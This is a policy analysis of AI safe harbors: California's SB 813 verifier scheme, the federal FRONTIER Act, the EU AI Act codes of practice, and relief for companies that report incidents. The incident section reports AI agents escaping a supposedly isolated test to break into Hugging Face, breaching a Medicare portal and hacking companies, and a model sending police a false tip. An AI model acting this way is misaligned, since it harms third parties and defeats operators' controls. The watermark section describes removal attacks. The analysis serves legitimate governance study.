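An applicant must submit its qualifications and the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The agency considers whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity.

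Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers the IVO's standards and methods, changes to its funding or governance that could affect its independence, and changes to the information in its application. The IVO can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why.

The signed law does not require an IVO's annual report to include assessment results. The 2025 version required certifiers to publish combined results and to say whether developers had made the changes the certifiers requested. Now one IVO could pass every model it assessed and another could fail half, and their annual reports might not show the difference. Ohio's cybersecurity defense has the same problem, since it leaves no public record that would show whether it works.

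No developer has to hire an IVO. Some may do so to reassure customers or insurers, or because other rules require an outside audit. Illinois will require annual audits of the largest developers, and a White House task force has given developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside auditors. A companion California law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

### How the verifier comes to choose the technique

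SB 813 doesn't name any safety technique, and the state will not write its own tests, though as late as July 2026 the bill would have created a seven-member commission to do so. The commission would have written one set of standards for checking compliance with state law and a more advanced set for systems that went well beyond what that law requires.

The Chamber of Commerce objected to the seven-member commission because no seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the commission because it could update standards without a new statute. Lawmakers dropped the commission in August. The agency must still consult working groups, which will include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the benchmarks will come from the IVOs.

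Suppose one IVO measures how often a red team gets past a chatbot's safeguards, while another measures how quickly a company's monitoring system detects an AI agent misbehaving. A developer that hires the first has a reason to spend money on filters and refusal training, and one that hires the second has a reason to improve its monitoring. Because the developer chooses the IVO, it has a lot of influence over which technique it gets credit for.

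This reduces the risk of lock-in. An IVO can change its tests without waiting for a legislature or agency to act, and different IVOs can reward different techniques. But the state has given up much of its control over quality, and it may have trouble removing an IVO whose methods are out of date. The 2025 version let the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation if new technology had made its methods obsolete, or if a system it had certified caused significant harm. The signed law doesn't list either as a reason for revocation, though the agency could perhaps rely on a more general reason, such as a failure to follow "appropriate standards".

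It is also unclear which audits will count in court. The sentence about lawsuits refers to "a standard identified under this chapter". The July version would have required the commission to publish standards, but the signed law only requires the agency to consider existing ones and gather views on them. A developer cannot yet know whether an IVO's own benchmark would qualify.

### The federal bill and the verifier's immunity

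The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead its six sponsors, three from each party. The bill went to House committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

A developer with over $1 billion in AI spending and over $50 million in revenue in the previous three years would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. Developers with over $10 billion in AI spending and over $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which would report at least every six months on whether the framework is good enough. The IVO's review matters because a developer can pass the audit with a framework that contains only commitments that are easy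 to keep.

The IVO would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. The result depends heavily on the verifier's method, even though the standard looks like a performance rule. Suppose a model brings $5 billion in benefits a year and could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the verifier puts the yearly chance of that disaster at 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is $100 million and the model passes. At 1 in 100, the expected cost is $10 billion and the model fails. Nobody could tell from experience which estimate was right before a disaster happened.

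As in California, an applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods. It would also have to explain how it would keep them up to date, and the Commerce Department would have to revoke its license if they became obsolete. An IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified proved insufficiently safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception would give IVOs a good reason to put their doubts in writing, though it might also lead to long lists of defensive warnings.

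The bill's verification rules protect the IVO, but not the developer, from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed its legal obligations could not be guilty of willful misconduct. No one could sue it for property damage.

The case for some protection is reasonable, because a small testing organization could never pay the damages from a catastrophe, and the fear of being sued for one might keep good organizations out of the market. But the bill goes further than this requires, since it protects even an IVO whose willful misconduct led to billions of dollars of property damage. A cap on damages, with compulsory insurance up to that amount, would keep some pressure on IVOs to work carefully. The SAFETY Act takes roughly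 this approach with sellers of anti-terrorism technology that DHS has designated but not certified.

Shielding the verifier from liability is still less dangerous than shielding the developer, because the developer decides which safeguards to build. In the earlier model, a developer that faces the full liability of 100 chooses the better technique whether or not victims can sue the verifier. Shielding both would be worst, because victims would have nobody to sue and the only penalty left for a careless check might be the loss of a license.

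The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws that impose new audit and risk-disclosure duties on developers, according to a summary on BillTrack50. SB 813 might survive because it doesn't require developers to do anything. Illinois's audit requirement looks more likely to be overridden.

### The case for competing verifiers

The idea behind these laws predates both. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and more effective methods, and the government removes those that fail to achieve the outcomes.

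Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, adapted the idea in the private governance proposal described at the start. Ball's version is voluntary and encourages developers to join by protecting them from some tort claims. Axios credits Ball with helping to come up with the idea behind SB 813.

Private verifiers are attractive mainly for their speed and expertise. They can pay more than a government agency and can drop a test as soon as researchers show that it doesn't work. In a statement, Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". The scrubber requirement shows how much this flexibility can matter, since its fixed target of 90% gave utilities no reason to remove more of the pollution.

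The signed version of SB 813 lacks two essential parts of Hadfield and Clark's scheme: a requirement to buy verification and a government-set outcome against which to judge the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act has both, although its outcome is very hard to measure.

The main objection is that verifiers will lower their standards to attract clients, a "race to the bottom" that the Senate Judiciary analysis warned of. In the earlier model, a company that has done nothing about safety would pay five times as much for a lenient verifier's certificate as a company with the better technique. Suppose the certificate removes 80% of a liability of 100. The unsafe company expects to pay 10 without it, so the certificate saves it 8. The company with the better technique expects to pay only 2, so the certificate saves it 1.60.

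A smaller legal reward reduces this problem. If an audit cut expected liability by only 10%, the unsafe company would gain 1 from a lenient audit instead of 8. California's weak credit for audits gives developers little reason to hire a verifier, but critics overlook that it also leaves little incentive to look for a lenient one.

A good reputation could also make a strict verifier more valuable to customers and insurers. But reputation works best when failures are common enough for people to notice. If a verifier of elevators were lenient, accidents would soon reveal it, but a lenient verifier of bioweapon safeguards might go many years without an accident.

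### The Gujarat experiment

Unusually good evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. Esther Duflo and co-authors ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

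About half of the plants stayed in the ordinary system. For the other 233, chosen at random, the experiment made four changes:

1. Plants could no longer choose their auditor, because the researchers assigned one at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of negotiating a price with the plant.
3. A separate technical team visited some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
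4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. With the four changes, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants subject to the changes also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

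The study is strong because the plants that faced the new rules were chosen at random. Unlike most studies of safe harbors, it also measured the outcome that ultimately matters, in this case pollution. Its main limitation is that it changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements.

### Applying the results to AI

SB 813 allows an IVO to take payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for the annual audits. Both rules prevent a developer from promising a bonus for a favorable report.

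This addresses only the most obvious conflict of interest. Auditors in Gujarat had a reason to lie even without a bonus, because an honest reading could lose them the next year's contract. An IVO would be in the same position. SB 813 requires none of the changes that the experiment made. The developer still chooses and pays the IVO, nobody has to repeat the IVO's tests, and the IVO earns nothing extra for accuracy.

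The pressure could be worse in AI because there are few large developers. An auditor in Gujarat could lose one factory as a client and still find work at many others. An IVO that specializes in frontier models might have only two or three clients, and losing one could put it out of business.

Verifiers can also depend on developers for things other than fees. In 2026 the independent evaluator METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the agents that took part in the attack. SB 813's rule on fees would do little about this kind of dependence, because the credits were not payment for a particular result. The dependence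 does not mean that METR's findings were wrong.

Some of the Gujarat changes would be easy to copy. Anthropic's 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly committee's analysis quotes, suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as the technical team in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. These extra assessments would be a better deterrent if the department ordered some at random instead of waiting until it suspected a problem.

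Rewarding accuracy would be harder. The Gujarat team could measure the gas coming out of a smokestack and compare the result with the auditor's figure, but no instrument can measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design AI evaluations that reliably measure what they should. A second red team could at least check whether the first had missed an easy way around a safeguard.

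Random assignment fits poorly with a voluntary law because a developer assigned a strict IVO could decline the audit, which the factories in Gujarat could not do. California could address this by giving an audit more credit in court if the state had picked the IVO. Developers could still choose their own IVO or skip the audit, but those that accepted an assigned IVO would have better evidence if someone sued them.

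## The EU AI Act: standards and codes as proof of compliance

California will treat an audit of an AI system as one piece of evidence in court. The European Union gives more protection to a company that follows an approved technical standard, because regulators must presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. The EU has long used this rebuttable presumption for products such as toys and machinery, and its AI Act of 2024 extends it to AI. The presumption applies to a company's duties under the Act, so it does not by itself block lawsuits by people an AI system has injured.

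### Standards and codes

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks a recognized standards body to write a "harmonized standard", a committee of experts drafts it, and the Commission checks the result against the law. If the Commission approves, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard gives a company the presumption of conformity only after that reference is published.

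The AI Act requires hiring software, for example, to have an appropriate level of accuracy. A standard could specify how to test the software and what to report. A company that followed the standard would not have to persuade a regulator that its own idea of "appropriate" was right. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities.

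Article 40, reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, offers this presumption for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software and AI safety components in medical devices, and for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

Article 56 of the Act also provides for codes of practice for general-purpose models. Until a harmonized standard exists, Articles 53 and 55 let developers rely on a code to show that they comply. A developer that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" (myctrl.tools, *Article 55.2*).

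| | Harmonized standard | Code of practice | Company's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Committees of European standards bodies | Independent experts, after wide consultation | The company |
| What following it gives a company | A presumption that it complies | A recognized way to show that it complies | Nothing until the Commission has assessed it |
| Available for general-purpose models | Not yet | Since July 2025 | Yes |

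A code therefore protects a developer less than a standard does. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission can find that a developer who followed the code broke the law, and it does not have to rebut a presumption of conformity first.

### What the safety chapter requires

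*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Before releasing a model, developers who sign the code must identify the model's risks, test for them, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not.

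| Subject | What the chapter fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Which other risks to add |
| Danger thresholds | Measurable, with at least one the model has not reached | Where to set them |
| Tests | At least state of the art, usually with outside evaluators as well | Which tests to run |
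| Safeguards on the model's behavior | Able to withstand attempts to get around them | Which safeguards to use |
| Security against theft | A list of named measures | Substitutes that achieve the same objective |

The chapter gives only examples of safeguards on the model's behavior. They include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and limiting access to vetted users. A developer could use all of these or use others instead.

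The chapter is much more specific about security. Developers must encrypt a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. Protecting the keys avoids the main flaw of the early breach notification laws, which excused companies that encrypted their data even if they then lost the key. Other measures include multi-factor authentication, background checks, and "sandboxes" that isolate a model so it cannot copy itself elsewhere.

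A developer can replace a named security measure if the alternative achieves the same objective, such as preventing anyone from reading the parameters in storage. It must justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This combines a technique rule, which gives certainty to developers that use the listed measures, with a performance rule, which lets them use a better measure if they find one.

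The extra justification costs money, but probably not enough to cause lock-in. In the earlier model, a company that faces the full liability of 100 would still choose the better technique unless justifying it cost more than 2.

### A moving standard

The chapter also requires the "state of the art" in many places, so its requirements change as methods improve. It defines the term as the forefront of research and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers themselves accept as best. A developer that tests its models the same way as other developers can therefore fall short of the state of the art. This is stricter than the RISE Act's standard for model cards, which compares a developer with its peers.

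This strict wording applies mainly to tests and risk estimates. Safeguards need only be "appropriate". Under the chapter's definition, that can mean best practice, but the introduction says appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art. It also suggests recognizing alternative methods that are at least as safe and more efficient, and considering them for wider adoption.

The drawback is uncertainty, since the chapter doesn't list state-of-the-art tests. A developer has to make its own case and may learn only later that the AI Office disagrees. The chapter offers its own presumption of compliance on just one subject, how a company divides responsibility for risk. A developer meets that measure if, for example, a board committee oversees risk and the executive who monitors it does not also run research or product development. Such arrangements are easy to check, but they are little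 evidence of whether a safeguard works. Even this measure needed a whole report to explain it, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which includes a detailed checklist.

The chapter shares a weakness with American medical device law. A developer can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, if its model is about as safe as a "safe reference model" and no more capable. The reference model must normally have passed a full assessment, but a model released before July 2025 can qualify without one if there are no reasonable grounds to think it too risky. American law similarly let new devices onto the market because they resembled devices sold before 1976. The problem should be smaller here because the new model can score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant tests, and frontier developers rarely release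 models that improve so little on older ones.

### Who signed, and what refusing costs

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the major Chinese developers are not on the list. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

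Signing the code is voluntary, and the Act imposes the same duties on companies that don't sign. They have to prove compliance by other means, which the Commission says involves more paperwork and less legal certainty. xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta for everything the Act requires of its models.

This matters more now that the Commission can punish violations. The rules became enforceable in 2026 for new models and will become enforceable in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Under Article 101 of the Act, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine, so signing may also reduce the penalty.

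The code's effect on what developers do is hard to judge because several signatories already published safety frameworks and tested their models for dangerous abilities before it existed. Its most valuable addition may be the reports to the AI Office, which developers can redact only if national security law requires it. The Illinois immunity bill, which accepted compliance with the EU's requirements as one way to qualify for immunity, would have allowed much broader redactions in a developer's own documents.

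### Marking AI-generated content

A separate, voluntary code names techniques more directly. It explains how to meet Article 50 of the Act, which requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognize it as artificial. The Commission published the final version on June 10, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The duty began on August 2, but systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply.

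The experts drafting the code chose two main techniques, signed metadata and watermarks, to be used together because neither is reliable enough alone.

**Signed metadata** is information attached to a file, such as which AI system made an image and when. The company adds a digital signature, a code that only it can produce. If someone changes the image or the information, the signature no longer matches. But anyone can remove the metadata by taking a screenshot, and many websites strip it from uploaded images.

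**A watermark** is a hidden pattern in the content itself. For text, the software can use a secret key to divide all words into two equal groups, "green" and "red", and make the model choose green words slightly more often. Human writing should be about half green. If 140 of 200 words are green, the chance of that happening by accident is less than 1 in 100 million.

Suppose someone then replaces half of those words at random. About 120 of the 200 would now be green, which happens by chance in about one in 350 human texts. A detector that flagged such texts would wrongly accuse nearly 3,000 people in a million. Longer texts are easier to identify. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al.) found that after people paraphrased a watermarked text, a detector needed about 800 tokens (roughly 600 words) on average to identify it while keeping false alarms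 to 1 in 100,000.

Image watermarks can survive ordinary changes such as compression, but not a determined attack. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Xuandong Zhao and co-authors added random noise to watermarked images and had a generative model clean them up. This removed 93% to 99% of the watermarks made by one particularly resilient method, while older attacks removed at most 3%.

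So marking helps identify AI content when the people sharing it aren't trying to hide its origin. It is much less effective against fraud and propaganda, because deceivers can remove the mark or use a downloadable model with the watermarking switched off.

The marking code gives no presumption of compliance, but it may still lead companies to standardize on its techniques. The law firm Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance. Kennedys, another law firm, made a similar prediction about an earlier draft in *The EU AI Act's draft Code of Practice on marking and labelling*, because there was no harmonized standard. Such standardization would be an example of the effect Morse describes, in which people treat anything outside a safe harbor as forbidden. A company with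 a better way to identify AI content might use watermarks anyway to avoid an argument with a regulator.

### Late standards and a later deadline

The standards for high-risk systems are far behind schedule. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, and the Commission formally asked for standards in 2023. The first public consultation on a draft standard, for quality management, opened on October 30, 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. As of February 2026, the Commission had not cited any AI Act standard in the Official Journal.

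The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that Colorado's repealed AI law had accepted as part of a defense, and judged it unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management. One reason was that ISO standards generally define risk by its effect on an organization's own objectives, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the start of the duties for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only bought itself more time.

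The delay also extends an incentive to keep old designs. If a high-risk system is on the market before the new deadline, the company can generally keep selling new units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that redesigns its hiring software in 2028 to make it fairer could have to comply with the whole Act, while a competitor that leaves its software alone would not. American utilities kept old coal plants running for decades under a similar exemption.

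If the standards are late again, the Commission can write "common specifications", which give the same presumption under Article 41. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead. Guidance would help companies understand their duties but would not give them the presumption.

### Who writes the standards

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the committee to disclose the experts' employers and, for consultants, their clients.

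The Commission replied that industry has a central role because it has the technical expertise and will use the standards. It also cited a 2025 survey by one of the committee's own groups, according to which more than half of the experts are independent or come from civil society, public authorities or universities. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association, leads the working group on risk and quality management.

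The survey is inconclusive. "Independent" experts may include consultants with industry clients, and outsiders cannot check because the committee does not publish affiliations. A head count is also a poor measure of influence when only some members can afford to attend every meeting. The Commission acknowledges that groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses struggle with the length and cost of standards work.

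On November 25, 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration in the Commission's oversight but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Openness matters more here than for most product standards. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the EU had never before used harmonized standards to certify respect for fundamental rights. How much bias to tolerate in hiring software, for example, is partly a political question, and engineers have no special authority to answer it.

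### Certainty or yesterday's methods

The best argument for the presumption is that it helps small companies. A large developer can pay lawyers and engineers to defend its own interpretation of "appropriate" accuracy, but a company with ten employees would rather follow a published test and know that it has done enough. Until the standards are published, small companies have the most to lose from vague requirements.

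The opposing argument is that slow committees standardize outdated methods. A test that JTC 21 chose in 2025 would be three years old when the last high-risk duties begin. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for reproducible tests that leave no room for arbitrary choices. This requirement improves certainty but favors methods old enough for experts to agree on. Large companies also have more opportunity to steer the choice toward methods they already use.

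Both arguments are right, and which matters more depends on how fast the technology changes. A standard for keeping records about hiring software could stay useful for years, but one for testing frontier models might be out of date before the Commission approved it. The Commission's current request to JTC 21 covers only high-risk systems, so frontier developers will probably rely on the code for some time. That is reasonable, because the experts finished the code less than a year after the Act entered into force and wrote it to allow for better methods. A harmonized standard would give developers more certainty, but it would be slower to change than the code it replaced.

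## Relief for companies that report AI incidents

The EU's code of practice requires developers that sign it to report serious incidents, but they have good reasons to say as little as they can. A candid report lays out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

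Reporting relief addresses this problem by reducing penalties or liability for a party that reports an incident. People often confuse it with a reporting exemption, like the one for encrypted data. Both are called safe harbors, but they have opposite effects on what regulators learn. If a hospital loses an encrypted laptop, an exemption means it doesn't have to report the loss, while relief would spare it a fine for the loss if it told the regulator.

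### Pilots who report their own mistakes

The best-known example of reporting relief is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since April 1976. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a pilots' association guide, traces the system to a 1974 crash whose investigation revealed how little information the industry shared. In December of that year, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots.

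Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers can report anything that might affect safety, even if it caused no harm. According to *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA receives the reports as a third party. The FAA licenses and punishes pilots, so few would admit mistakes to it directly. NASA removes the names and publishes its findings, and a federal regulation restricts the FAA's use of the reports for enforcement.

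People who file reports also get some protection if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. The law firm Shackelford explains that the FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but will waive the penalty if the pilot filed a report within 10 days. According to NASA, the violation must be inadvertent, and the pilot must have no other violation on record from the previous five years. The system doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards any reports of them with the name still attached.

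According to the aviation website Boldmethod, the system has received over 1.5 million reports. AOPA says pilots often file to get the waiver. When the FAA moved to narrow the protection in 1979, critics warned Congress that safety would suffer. But people kept reporting, so fairly modest relief seems to be enough to keep reports coming in. The number of reports doesn't show how many crashes the system has prevented, and because reporting is voluntary, nobody can use the reports to calculate how common a mistake is.

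An AI version would have trouble keeping reporters anonymous. NASA can hide one pilot's identity among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and readers could often guess which of them had an incident. The aviation system also protects individuals, while most AI proposals would protect companies. Taking reports directly from engineers might reveal problems that their employers would prefer not to report.

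### The EPA Audit Policy

EPA has offered relief to companies under its Audit Policy since the 1990s. To qualify, a company must discover a violation itself, disclose it within 21 days, correct it and take steps to prevent another. EPA then waives all of the punitive part of the fine if the company found the violation through a regular audit or similar system, and 75% of it if not. EPA can still collect any money the company saved by breaking the rule, and it gives no relief for repeat violations or those that caused serious harm.

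The policy is a statement of how EPA will treat companies that come forward, and the guide *Looking for Trouble?* stresses that it is not a law. EPA can waive its own fines under the policy, but it cannot stop a neighbor from suing over a leak.

EPA has called the policy's track record a success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations companies disclosed with those EPA found through its usual enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor and less likely to involve emissions. Over 90% of them were failures to file reports or keep records, according to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*.

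A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a company discovers a violation that carries a fine *F*. If the violation becomes known, the company will also face other costs *D*, such as cleanup, lawsuits and lost customers. There is a chance *q* that someone will find out even if the company says nothing. If the regulator waives a share *s* of the fine for a company that reports, reporting is cheaper than silence when

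(1 − *s*)*F* + *D* < *q*(*F* + *D*).

The table applies this to two invented violations, with a complete waiver of the fine and a 10% chance of discovery.

| Violation | Fine | Other costs | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing paperwork | $100,000 | $2,000 | $10,200 | $2,000 |
| Toxic leak | $100,000 | $500,000 | $60,000 | $500,000 |

The company reports the missing paperwork and hides the leak. Waiving the fine does little to change the decision to hide the leak, because the fine is a small part of what the company would pay. To get the company to report the leak, the regulator would have to raise the chance of discovery above 83% or add a separate penalty for concealment. With a 10% chance of discovery, that penalty would have to exceed $4.4 million.

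Reporting relief therefore works best for events that harmed nobody, since there is no loss to sue over and *D* is small. This may be one reason so many reports go to the aviation system, which covers near misses but not accidents. For serious incidents, relief needs to be combined with a legal duty to report and a real risk of getting caught. In a separate study of the Audit Policy, Short and Toffel found that companies were most likely to come forward when they feared discovery. The evidence is mixed, however, because other researchers found no link between inspections and disclosures.

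A regulator also needs to know whether companies that report behave better afterward. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. These companies' compliance and environmental performance improved, and regulators shifted their attention to other companies. Selection could explain part of the improvement, since a company that volunteers for such a program may already be improving.

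The average result may also not apply to plants with poor records. In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of fewer accidental toxic releases at plants with clean records, but no such evidence at plants with poor ones. A regulator can reasonably reward a report with a smaller fine, but it should inspect the company less often only if the company has a good record.

### What AI developers must report

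No US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior by their models, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and state breach laws apply if personal data leaks. A few states and the EU impose other duties. The table is based on *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

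| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incidents" involving the most advanced general-purpose models | Without undue delay |

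California's definition mostly requires that harm has already occurred. It covers death or injury that results from stolen or altered model weights (parameters) or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophe. Only one part can apply before any harm occurs. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, if the behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

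The EU's definition also centers on harm, including harm to health, property, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack in an environment it thought was isolated. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the think tank GovAI. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, although Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether the company had to. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and began investigating.

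Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold in the state laws. Companies have therefore decided for themselves when to disclose incidents, and some have been slow. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

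Companies sometimes report an incident late because they were slow to detect it. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but the company didn't detect this until late September, and it told the police in early October. Relief would have done little to speed up that report unless it had also encouraged Anthropic to watch its models more closely.

A duty to report can discourage a company from looking for incidents, because the reporting deadline starts to run only when the company discovers one. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's law gives some parties a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports less burdensome to file. They also note that developers often cannot see incidents involving models that other people have downloaded and run themselves. Relief for developers would not bring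 those unseen incidents to light.

### From threats to relief

The White House has tried both threats and relief. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that in October 2026 the leaders of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned AI companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". The task force did little to back up the warning. At its first formal meeting that week, it discussed no new laws or rules, but it put Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, in charge of designing a system for AI labs to report incidents.

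The day after that meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines incidents much more broadly than the state laws do. Under the guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if they affect nobody outside the company. An attack in which an outsider tricks the agent does not count. A control near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly qualify as a control incident.

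By November 12 the task force was discussing relief, but accounts differ on who would get it. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), members considered how to let providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Reporting standards for AI developers were a separate item. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a summary on a software company's website, describes advice to federal agencies to limit liability for at least 12 months for AI companies that report incidents. The Reuters account is safer to rely on because it draws on a statement from the administration.

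Under a White House memo dated December 7, agencies are to spend the next 12 months encouraging companies to report cyber incidents voluntarily, including those they have no duty to disclose (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*, citing Bloomberg). Agencies should also propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. The 12 months therefore seem to be the time agencies have to act rather than a year of guaranteed protection for companies. Companies remain responsible for fixing the flaws they report.

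The memo's value to AI developers is uncertain because it deals with the threats companies face. A bank that reports a break-in is usually the victim, but a developer reporting that its own agent broke into a bank is the source of the harm, and protecting the developer from the bank's lawsuit would leave the bank with the loss. Agencies can reduce their own penalties without creating this problem, but their policies cannot block private lawsuits, for the same reason that EPA's Audit Policy does not bind a polluter's neighbors.

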